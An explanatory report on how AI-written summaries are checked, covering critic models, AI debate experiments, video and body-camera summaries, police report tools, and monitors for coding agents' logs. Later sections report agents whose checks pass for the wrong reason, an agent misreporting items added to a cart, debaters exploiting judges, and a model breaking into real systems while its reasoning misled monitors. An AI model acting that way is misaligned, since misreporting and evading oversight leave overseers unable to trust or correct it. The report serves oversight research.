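Reviewers could have been accepting false criticisms, so the researchers also had writers produce summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it, still less than half. The writers considered 73% of the criticisms valid when reviewers worked alone and 71% when they had help, so most of the extra faults were real.

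Criticisms of omissions, which people and judge models both find hard to notice, increased the most. Most of the extra faults were minor, though reviewers found more serious ones too. For summaries the model had written itself, the share in which reviewers found any fault rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, which shows that reviewers without a critic had overrated the summaries.

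The critic in that comparison was the same model that wrote the summaries, so a model can find some of its own mistakes. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to criticise them improved even faster. However, the models seemed better at telling good summaries from flawed ones than at explaining the flaws, and this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. A critic that rates a summary as poor without giving a reason the reviewer can check is little help.

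### When a critic is worth having

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In some trials, the judge also heard from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution.

In three of the five pairings of models, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and adding it made no difference. The judges in those two pairings also checked the solutions much less often after the critic gave its opinion, which they treated as testimony. A reviewer who does the same is in effect letting a second model make the decision.

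A single round of criticism gave nearly all of the benefit, and letting the proposer and critic answer each other added nothing measurable. This may not carry over to summaries, because the judges could see everything they needed to check a solution. An organisation considering a critic could run a similar test by planting errors in some summaries, then checking whether the critic finds more of them than human reviewers do and whether the reviewers look up the passages the critic cites.

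A reviewer may find it hard to tell whether a criticism is fair. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes adding a criticism of the criticism, on the theory that each step is easier to judge than the one before. Suppose a critic complains that the summary of an inquiry leaves out an engineer's warning about a valve. A second critic replies that the phrase "staff raised safety concerns" covers it. The reviewer then only has to decide whether that phrase is specific enough. The paper reports that people evaluated answers more effectively with these chains of criticism than when they assessed the answers directly.

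### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Each debater tries to convince a judge, but a false statement is risky because the opponent has read the same text and can expose it. The method therefore depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

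A debater could still invent a passage, and a judge without the text couldn't tell. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) therefore used software that searches the source for each quotation and marks it as verified only if the words match exactly. They told judges to trust only verified quotations.

Suppose an AI summarises a story about people trapped on an alien ship and writes that the ship is taking them to bounty hunters. The following exchange is adapted from arguments that professional writers produced for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022).

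The first debater defends the claim. It quotes the machine that runs the ship, which warns that its masters will be displeased "if you arrive in a damaged condition". It then argues that bounty hunters usually want their captives unharmed. The software finds the quoted words in the story and marks them as verified.

The second debater replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes another of the machine's lines: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." The software verifies this quotation too. The first quotation fits either account, but the second gives the masters a different motive. Unless the first debater can produce better evidence, the judge should reject the claim.

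The judge has now read fewer than twenty words of the story. That can be enough because each debater has a reason to quote anything else in the text that would hurt the other's case. If a later scene mentioned a bounty, the first debater should have quoted it, and the fact that it didn't is evidence that no such scene exists.

The judge also doesn't have to read more when the source is longer. Khan and colleagues limited each debate to 900 words, which takes about three and a half minutes to read. A judge could therefore read debates on all 24 claims in a typical summary of a novel in less than an hour and a half, compared with nearly six hours for the novel. If the debaters agree on most of the claims, the judge needs even less time.

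### The experiments on QuALITY

Most tests of debate about long texts use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction stories. The experiments give the judge two answers, one right and one wrong.

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for each answer and support it with one to three quotations. Judges had 90 seconds with the story, not enough to read it. On about half of the questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had the quotations, and 71.7% when they had both the quotations and the arguments. The other questions showed the same pattern, so debate did no better than the quotations alone.

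The arguments in that study didn't respond to each other, which might have been why it failed. In the two-turn study, the researchers added counter-arguments, gave judges five minutes and kept only the judges who had done better than the other half in a pilot. Judges with arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for those with only the story and quotations. The difference was not statistically significant, but debate had again failed to beat the baseline.

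Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely and recruited more skilled debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team. They used a different baseline, called consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The researchers assigned the adviser the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

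Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Their accuracy in debates was 8.5 points below the 92.5% that the researchers estimated was the highest achievable, although they saw only 3.5% of the story on average. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the key evidence.

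When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story and often repeated itself. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who did better when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues got much better results with AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model selected the most persuasive one. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

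| Help the judge received | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | not tested | 92.5% |

Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser or no help. The AI judge still did clearly worse with debate than when it could read the story. In earlier work, people with unlimited reading time scored 89% on hard QuALITY questions. Khan and colleagues selected questions on which those readers agreed, so they expected people who read the story to score higher than 89% on this set.

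More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. This is encouraging because training teaches a model to produce whatever wins approval. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a similar advantage with models trained to win. On hard questions, judges were right 65.7% of the time with debate and 56.7% with a single adviser. They were right 62.0% of the time with two advisers who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other, so much of the gain came from hearing both sides.

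Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine tasks with four AI judges. In three of the tasks, including QuALITY, the judge could not see the article. On these, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, and all but the weakest judge did better with debate than when answering alone without the article. No judge, even a weak one, did better with debate than with the article itself. On tasks with nothing hidden, debate had little or no advantage over letting a weaker judge answer alone.

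### Quotations or arguments

Different baselines help explain the early failures and the later successes. Parrish and colleagues found that arguments added nothing to well-chosen quotations. The later studies mostly compared two rival debaters with one adviser or none, and usually found that the debaters were better.

Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges were more accurate when debaters could only provide quotations than when they could also argue, because the arguments helped whoever was defending the wrong answer. The most useful part of a debate may therefore be the evidence chosen by two sides with opposite aims. A reviewer could ask one model for the passages that best support a claim and another for those that most undermine it, without asking either for arguments.

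Comparing debate with a single adviser also favours debate, since the adviser defends the wrong answer half of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested cases where the adviser, or one of the debaters, defended the answer the model would have chosen. On the tasks with a hidden article, that answer was right 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall with the single adviser than with debate. But they were much worse at noticing when that answer was wrong with the adviser than with debate.

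Which is better therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If most claims in a summary are true, an opponent will persuade the judge to reject some of the true ones. That may be acceptable in an asylum case, where one false claim can do serious harm, but it may be a waste of time for the notes of a routine meeting.

### People and AI systems as judges

The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues began with no strong opinion about the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested judges who may already have believed the wrong answer. They chose between two statements on a little-known scientific or technical topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The study used no source text.

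| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | no |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

People who questioned a single adviser instead did not improve, going from 51% to 49%. Debate clearly corrected some people's mistakes, but it didn't make them reliable. After the debate, 53 of 92 people (58%) answered correctly, and the 95% interval of about 47% to 68% includes the 50% expected from guessing. Confidence did help identify correct judgments, though. In a larger group that also included people who went on to discuss the debate, judgments made with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time.

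The paper's title is a little too sweeping about AI judges, since GPT-5.2 improved. Most of the others had little room to improve, probably because they had learned the facts in training. A model judging claims about a new novel lacks such knowledge, as did Khan and colleagues' AI judges, which gained 28 points from debate. More worryingly, reading the debates reduced the accuracy of Gemma, a very small model, to about the level of guessing, so a developer who used such a judge for training could be rewarding the wrong answers.

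Carro and colleagues cite two other papers from 2026 in which developers do train models this way. One found that debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model gets high scores without doing the task properly, compared with a standard method based on AI feedback. The other found that training raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

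### What a quotation can't settle

An exact match shows only that the words appear in the source. If a novel says "Nobody believed that Nora had sold the house", a debater can quote "Nora had sold the house" and the software will verify it. The software would also verify a murderer's false alibi, because the murderer does say those words in the novel. The machine's line about a damaged condition was a genuine quotation too.

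In a debate, the opponent is supposed to supply whatever the other side leaves out, such as the rest of a sentence or the murderer's later confession, but this doesn't always happen. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates that ended in a mistake, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge missed it. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the most common cause of mistakes was also a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater chose quotations badly.

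Debaters can't quote something that isn't in the source. This causes little trouble when a summary invents an event, such as the confrontation between Patricia and June over a stolen manuscript, because the debater defending the claim has to produce the scene. It is a bigger problem when a summary correctly says that something didn't happen, for example that a plant's director never answered an engineer's warning. The debater defending this claim has nothing to quote, while the opponent can quote an email in which the director thanks the engineer for a different message. Software can confirm that a word never appears in the source, but it can't as easily confirm that nobody made the same point in other words.

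A debate can expose an important omission from a summary. If the summary leaves out an engineer's warning, a critic that notices can quote the warning, and the judge can see that the summary doesn't mention it. But no quotation can show that a summary leaves out nothing important, so a debate can't prove that a summary is complete.

Some claims depend on evidence scattered through the text. If a narrator slowly comes to resent her sister, the evidence may be thirty small remarks, none of which proves much, and the opponent can answer with three affectionate ones. Debate can cope with some scattered evidence. Michael and colleagues chose questions that required more than one or two sentences of context, but their stories were short. The debaters showed judges about 970 characters of a typical story, or 3.5% of it. The same number of characters would be about 0.2% of a 90,000-word novel, and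 showing 3.5% of the novel would mean about 12 minutes of reading for each disputed claim.

### Hidden text and unreadable text

In most of these experiments, the researchers hid the story from the judges. Hiding a short text only imperfectly imitates a source that is too long to read. Kenton and colleagues call the restriction artificial and point out that future AI systems may differ from their supervisors in reasoning and knowledge as well as in what they have read.

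The test is harder than real work in one respect. Someone reviewing a summary of a novel can usually open the book at the quoted page and read the surrounding paragraphs, which would immediately expose the shortened quotation about Nora's house. But the judges in the first study by Parrish and colleagues could also see the surrounding text by clicking on a quotation, and the arguments still didn't help.

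In other respects, the test is too easy. The stories in Khan and colleagues' experiment had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, so the debaters could easily process the whole text. Models make more mistakes about whole novels, and a debater that has overlooked a scene can't quote it. Each question also had one right answer and one wrong one, whereas real summaries contain some claims that are only partly supported. A judge who has to pick a side will get some of those claims wrong, however good the debate is.

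The researchers also chose the questions in advance. With a real summary, a debate can start only if a model disputes something. If the summariser, the critic and both debaters are copies of one model and all mistake the invitation to dance in *Pride and Prejudice* for a marriage proposal, none of them will dispute the claim, and the judge will never hear about the mistake.

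## What changes when the material is hours of footage?

Software can verify a quotation from a novel by matching its words, but a recording of a punch or a collision contains no description to match until a person or a model writes one. A system therefore has to convert pictures and sound into a form a language model can process, and any event lost in that conversion will be missing from the summary.

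### How a model takes in video

A camera typically records 25 or 30 pictures, called frames, each second, but models usually receive far fewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash samples one frame a second along with the sound (Hoeben-Kuil, van Dijck and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?*). Other systems take a fixed number of frames, however long the video is. In *LVSum*, Patel, Ozyildirim and colleagues (2026) gave each model 96 evenly spaced frames and a transcript with timestamps.

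For longer recordings, a system may describe short segments in words and then work from the descriptions. *MemLife* (2026) uses a written "memory" of each 30 seconds of first-person video. The search tool in *EgoWitness* (2026) searches captions and transcripts for promising moments, then inspects the video there, starting at one frame a second. This saves a lot of processing. But if no caption mentions a dropped bag, searching the captions for it probably won't find the right moment.

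A short event can also fall between two frames. If it is shorter than the gap and equally likely to start at any time:

chance that a frame shows the event = length of the event ÷ gap between frames

| Sampling | Gap between frames | Event of half a second | Event of 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame a second | 1 second | 50% | 100% |
| 96 frames from 16 minutes | 10 seconds | 5% | 30% |
| 96 frames from 55 minutes | 34 seconds | 1.5% | 9% |
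| 96 frames from an eight-hour shift | 5 minutes | 0.2% | 1% |

The videos that Patel and colleagues used average 16 minutes, and the longest is 55 minutes. If no frame shows a shove, even an excellent model can detect it only from the sound or the aftermath.

A system needs two frames a second, or 57,600 in total, to be sure of catching every half-second event in an eight-hour shift. A context window of 1 million tokens would have room for about 17 tokens per frame, so the system has to work through the footage in pieces. *OmniEye* (2026), a system for police footage, does this with about a thousand frames per minute.

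Even a frame from the right moment may not show what happened. In a CCTV example from *Video Summarisation with Incident and Context Information using Generative AI* (2025), the model describes the frame at 19 seconds as showing a motorcyclist "who has been knocked off his bike by a car". A single still can show a rider on the ground near a car, but not how he got there. The model may have guessed correctly, but a summary based on that description would present the guess as something the camera recorded.

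### A collision missing from 19 of 20 summaries

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested AI summaries of a simple event. In a 25-second clip made with the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, a red car turns at a junction with a stop sign and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. A second clip is nearly identical but has a yield sign instead. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised both clips five times, producing 20 summaries. The prompt asked for at least 300 words of neutral, factual description.

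SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes 20 AI summaries of a clip in which a car hits a pedestrian. Nineteen of them never mentioned the collision, and on average the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details. Each contained between 7 and 21 mistakes. In one summary, the pedestrian never stepped into the road. Sixty percent of the summaries added things that were not in the clip, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles.

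Frame sampling probably doesn't explain the omission. At one frame a second, a model would receive about 25 frames, and a few of them should show the pedestrian on the ground or getting up. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate in Vectara's test of article summaries, but at least nine of its ten video summaries in this study left out the collision.

Twenty summaries of nearly the same scene can't establish a general error rate, and a different prompt might have produced better ones. The clip was also very short, and summarising an hour of footage in which a collision takes half a second is probably harder.

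Models have trouble with real traffic footage too. Hoeben-Kuil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two or three sentences about each of 120 short YouTube clips of legal problems, such as mouldy flats and car crashes. Reviewers found 55% of the summaries free of false details and 64% complete, though they often disagreed about completeness. Summaries of traffic clips were by far the worst. When the car was moving, the model often invented the sequence of events. The researchers think this may be because it received only one frame a second. Summaries were better when the clip had a voice-over, but the model sometimes followed the narrator's account even when the picture didn't support it.

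People who saw an event may not notice mistakes in a summary of it. Sim, Eiger and Kohno tested this with 331 people, 328 of whom passed the attention checks. Participants watched one of two clips, came back 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary, and answered 12 two-option questions. Some of the summaries gave the wrong road sign. Of the people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% correctly remembered which sign they had seen, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

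This gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the accurate summaries may account for part of it, since they reminded people of the right answer. If half of the participants were in each group, the 95% interval around 44.8% would be about 37% to 52%, which is compatible with guessing, although SmarterArticles describes the figure as worse than a coin toss. People hadn't forgotten the whole clip, since 96.6% remembered whether it took place by day or at night.

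The researchers made the misleading summaries by swapping the road signs in AI-written text, so the experiment doesn't show how the models' own mistakes would affect memory. It also doesn't show whether people would forget a collision because a summary left it out, and a collision is presumably harder to forget than a road sign. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), the misleading summaries did as much harm whether people thought an AI system or a person had written them.

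A police officer who checks an AI-written draft from memory could therefore start to remember the incident as the draft describes it. Officers could reduce this risk by writing down what they remember before they open the draft.

### Tests on longer videos

The 72 videos in LVSum last 10 to 55 minutes, much longer than those in earlier video summarisation datasets. Up to ten people watched each video, marked the segments that mattered most and described them. The models had to do the same. The table shows how well the models' choices agreed with people's, measured by Kendall's tau, and how well each description matched the sound and picture of its segment, as rated by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

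| Who chose the segments | Agreement with people | Match with the footage, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.134 | 3.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.101 | 3.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.089 | 4.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.064 | 3.90 |
| Random choice | 0.013 | 3.91 |

The ratings in the last column are supposed to measure faithfulness, but people scored slightly lower than random choice, so the ratings can't be measuring it well. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated its own summaries highest, which may be self-preference. The agreement scores do separate the models from random choice, but they are low even for people. People evidently disagree a lot about which moments of a video matter, which makes it hard to say what counts as an omission.

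The models relied more on speech than on pictures. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.089 with only the transcript, 0.062 with only the frames and 0.101 with both.

*From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) provides better evidence on faithfulness. It tested four systems on 27 published body-camera recordings from 16 UK police forces. Each system transcribed the speech and listed events of 16 types, such as handcuffing and Taser use, with start and end times. The paper's own system, which includes GPT-5, did best on five of the six measures, but 13.6% of the events it reported had no support in the recording. It also attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker, an error that could make a police report say that a suspect made a threat that came from an officer.

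The system's F1 for detecting events was 63.1 out of 100. If its precision and recall were equal, it failed to match more than a third of the real events, though it may have detected some of those and given the wrong type or time.

These results don't show how the systems would do on an ordinary shift. The longest recording lasts less than 16 minutes, and news outlets had published most of the recordings, often because the incident was serious. All four systems did worse on the longer recordings. The systems may also have missed more events than were counted, because two other models drafted the list of events, and the people who corrected it may not have added everything those models overlooked.

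*EgoProbe* (2026) found that models also do worse on questions about what happened much earlier in first-person video. Average accuracy on its multiple-choice questions was 48% when the relevant moment was recent and 35% when it was furthest back. Guessing would score about 25%.

*Unified Agentic Video Editing Across Levels of Complexity and Creativity* (2026) reports better results from AI tools that cut story videos down to short narrated ones. A model answered 96% of quiz questions correctly with the shortened video and 69% without it. Its few mistakes with the video concerned finer details that the short version left out. Many of the questions were probably easy to guess, given the 69%, so the 96% overstates how complete the summaries are.

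### Police reports drafted from sound

Axon, which also sells body cameras, makes Draft One, the best-known tool for drafting police reports. The tool uses a recording's sound but not its picture. According to the ACLU (2024), a US civil liberties organisation, an officer selects a recording, the software transcribes the sound, and a language model turns the transcript into a first-person report. The officer can edit the report before swearing that it is true. In an Associated Press story published by Fortune (2024), a police sergeant in Oklahoma City used AI to draft a report on a search that had lasted nearly an hour. He would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing it.

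A transcript can't show that a man had his hands up, or that an officer handcuffed him without a word. According to Axon's product card, officers can add details by narrating during the incident or afterwards. The report's account of silent events therefore depends on what the officer says or adds.

Axon told Police Magazine that it had calibrated the model to prevent speculation, and that officers have to sign off on each report's accuracy. The drafts also contain placeholders in brackets where officers should add their own observations. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, points out that officers can quickly delete them. After investigating in 2025, EFF concluded that nobody could meaningfully audit how police used the tool. It found that when a report contained a mistake, no record showed whether the officer or the AI had made it.

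California's governor signed SB 524, a law on police reports written with AI, on 10 October 2025. According to GovBuddy's *SB 524*, these reports must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign a statement that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. The police department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, and record who used the tool and which footage it relied on, according to a California State Senate press release. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls California the first state to require this kind of disclosure, although EFF had already mentioned Utah as a state passing laws on these tools.

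The first draft lets a defence lawyer see what the officer changed, but the lawyer needs the recording to find a mistake that the officer left in. The officer could also rely on memory when signing the required statement, and the draft may already have altered that memory.

Independent evaluations have found little benefit so far. Mustafa and Husain cite a randomised trial in which using AI to draft reports from body-camera audio didn't change how long they took to complete. ACLU of Oregon describes a study in which 92 senior officers read 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The officers had spent an average of 22 years approving reports, but they did no better than chance at telling which ones involved AI. Supervisors therefore can't rely on style to decide which reports need a closer check.

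Neither result shows whether the reports were accurate. Mustafa and Husain say that earlier evaluations of AI tools for body-camera footage measured adoption and time saved. None checked whether the reported events appeared in the recording or whether each remark was attributed to the right person.

### Checks that suit footage

If every claim in a summary has a timestamp, a reviewer can watch the few seconds that should support it. For 24 claims at 20 seconds each, that takes eight minutes, however long the recording is. This check can catch invented events and words attributed to the wrong person, but only if the reviewer opens the timestamps. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) used a model instructed to give convincing false answers about videos. The paper's example of a convincing false answer cites the video at 1:32 for a protest of about 1,200 people,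 when the correct number was 500.

The reviewer should also watch a little before and after the stated time. Mustafa and Husain accepted an event's timing if the overlap between the predicted and actual times was at least 30% of the total time they covered. For example, a prediction of 0:10 to 0:20 would count as correct for a struggle that lasted from 0:14 to 0:30, but a reviewer who stopped at 0:20 would miss most of the struggle.

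Software can do part of this work. In *MemLife*, a model compares each description with the frames and transcript of its 30-second segment and removes or weakens anything they don't support. But the model is instructed to treat vague or incomplete descriptions as supported, so "Two men talk in a car park" would pass even if one of them then hits the other. A check that uses the same sampled frames as the summary will also have the same gaps.

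To estimate how much the summaries leave out, people have to watch randomly chosen segments in full, with the sound on. Before reading the summary, they should write down what happens in the segment, so that the summary doesn't influence what they notice or remember. It makes sense to take extra segments from long or noisy recordings, where the systems did worse, and to weight the results accordingly. But a small sample of segments, like a small sample of passages from a transcript, will probably miss any one brief event.

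If people know in advance which events matter, a separate detector can search all of the footage for them, as long as it samples frames often enough to catch the shortest one. If it reports handcuffing at 12:40 and the summary doesn't mention any, a reviewer can watch that moment. *OmniEye* does something similar by giving every stretch of every recording a category, a score for how unusual it is, a transcript and a set of flags before anyone asks a question.

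False alarms limit how widely a department can use such a detector. If it wrongly flags 1% of ten-second segments, an hour of footage produces between three and four false alarms. A reviewer who takes 30 seconds to check each one needs less than two minutes, which is reasonable for a single case. For the 26,630 hours that officers in St. Paul recorded in three months, checking the false alarms would take about 800 hours.

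A detector finds only the kinds of events it was set up to find, so people watching random segments should note any other events that the summaries leave out, such as an officer ignoring a request for medical help.

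## How are summaries of codebases and AI agents' logs checked?

Reviewers can run a program, so they can test some claims in a summary of code without reading the code. Suppose a summary of quiz software contains the claim that an answer counts as correct only if it matches the answer key exactly. The reviewer types "NYC" where the key has "New York City". If the software accepts the answer, the claim is false. If the software rejects it, the claim has passed one test but could still be false, for example if the software ignores capitalization.

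A mathematical proof can establish a claim about software for every possible input, for instance that the software always returns a list of names in alphabetical order. A program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof. Someone still has to translate the English claim into a formal statement, and the translation can be wrong. For example, software that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in alphabetical order", so the statement also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

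Other claims need evidence beyond test runs. A summary may state that a program waits three seconds between payments to avoid overloading the bank. A test run can confirm the wait but not the reason, which may appear only in an old email. If the summary calls the design easy to extend, an experienced engineer has to judge that. If a summary states that a program never sends pupils' answers to another company, a thousand test runs in which it sent nothing don't confirm the claim, because the program might send them under conditions that weren't tested, such as on the last day of the month. A proof could rule this out, but it would have to cover the whole program and every outside component it uses.

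### When all the tests pass

Most software comes with tests, and coding agents often report that all of them pass. But software can pass its tests without behaving as documented, as Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* They took the code for 100 software tasks and changed five documented behaviours in each. After each of the 500 changes, the existing tests still passed, but a new test written for that change failed. In one of their illustrations, which resembles the quiz software, the documentation specifies exact matching, but the altered code accepts answers with a similar meaning.

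The researchers kept only changes that the existing tests missed, so the result doesn't show how often tests miss a change in practice. But it suggests that a reviewer should write tests based on the summary's claims instead of relying on the tests that came with the code.

These changes form one part of AgentMonBench, a benchmark for models that monitor coding agents. It tests how well models compare code with a description of it, a skill needed to check summaries of codebases, but it doesn't score such summaries. It has three tasks, each with 100 examples.

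In the first task, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documentation, and the model has to find behaviour in the code that the documentation no longer mentions. A reviewer checking a summary of code for omissions has to do the same. In the second, the model has to find and explain the silent changes. The third uses logs of real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The model has to identify the decision the user should have had a chance to confirm, such as deleting saved data the user wanted to keep.

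The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the eight models. In each cell, the first number is the model's score when it received the code or log in its ordinary form, and the second is its score with the researchers' tool, which groups related pieces of evidence and records where each came from.

| Model | Omitted requirements | Silent changes explained | Decisions to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
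| Kimi K3 | 49.4 / 55.8 | 69.0 / 73.0 | 42.0 / 50.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.1 / 52.6 | 67.8 / 71.0 | 44.3 / 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.6 / 50.5 | 59.8 / 59.8 | 48.0 / 49.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.8 / 33.1 | 22.3 / 26.8 | 37.8 / 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.3 / 21.8 | 13.5 / 16.0 | 25.8 / 28.0 |

Two judge models gave these scores, so the scores have the usual uncertainty of model judgments. A simpler measure that needs no judge is how often a model cited at least one of the right passages in the third task. The best models did so in 55 of 100 sessions with the ordinary log and 61 with the tool.

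Real codebases and logs are often much longer than the ones in the benchmark, which averaged about 23,000 tokens for code and 54,000 for logs. Even in the benchmark, the share of sessions in which the models cited a correct passage fell, across three of them, from 67% for the shortest third of the logs to 42% for the longest third. The third task also includes only decisions that a user noticed and disliked. Nobody knows how the models would do on decisions that users overlooked, which are the ones a monitor most needs to find.

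Sun and colleagues also connected their tool to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one task, the checks of a connection to an outside service passed only because the program had reused a saved response, which shows that an executable check can pass for the wrong reason. Codex disclosed the reuse when it had the tool but not otherwise. The five cases are illustrations and do not measure a success rate.

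### The agent's words and the record of events

An agent's log contains error messages, file contents and web pages from the computer or website the agent uses, along with the agent's own plans, reasoning and progress notes. If only the agent's own words support a claim, a summary can repeat that claim faithfully and still be wrong about what happened.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study participant who ordered a pizza and two side dishes through an agent that controls a web browser. The log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

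*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes software that separates an agent's own statements from evidence that comes from outside the agent. The software splits the user's request into requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent acts as if a requirement has been met, whether the agent's own statements support that, and whether any outside evidence supports it. Every "yes" must cite a place in the log.

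Suppose a user asks for a hotel with parking. The agent writes that a certain hotel has parking and books it, but no page it opened mentions parking. The software would label this requirement "self grounded" to show that the only evidence is the agent's own statement. But it wouldn't list the requirement as a mismatch, so a reader who checks only the mismatches would miss it. People rated explanations based on the software's reports as more faithful and more complete than explanations a model wrote directly from the log.

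Anthropic (2026) made this kind of mistake about its own models. During cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration gave Claude models internet access, and they broke into real systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's first account, in July 2026, relied on such statements and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The company now says it shouldn't have made strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model wrote.

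Part of the new evidence came from rerunning the model from different points in the log after editing what it had seen. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly behaved as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Rerunning a model this way is the closest a reviewer of a log can get to running a program. To check a summary's claim that an agent did something because of a particular message, a reviewer can change the message, rerun the agent and see whether its behaviour changes.

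The model's written reasoning also misled new monitors that Anthropic tested. These monitors read an agent's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced them that the harm wasn't real. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when Anthropic showed them single outputs from the incident without the surrounding log. A judge model that checks a summary of a log should therefore read some of the outside evidence without the agent's commentary.

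### Better displays for human reviewers

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check an agent's work, with 12 participants in each. In the first, participants used the agent's existing display, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. They could correct the agent, but the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass. Participants found the display long and repetitive. In most of the failed appetiser searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the relevant section, and a list of completed steps doesn't draw attention to such omissions.

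The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process. A flowchart makes a sensible plan easy to see, but it can hide a mistake in one step, such as reading the wrong price.

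For the last study, the researchers built a display listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They report its effects as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Outcome with the new display | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when people missed an error | 0.85 |

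With the new display, people found errors sooner, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. A company that measured only speed and confidence would conclude that the display was a clear success.

### Summaries that agents write for their successors

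An agent that works for a long time fills its context window. It then summarizes its work, the software discards most of the earlier history, and the agent continues from the summary. Often no person reads these handoff summaries, although they determine what the agent does next.

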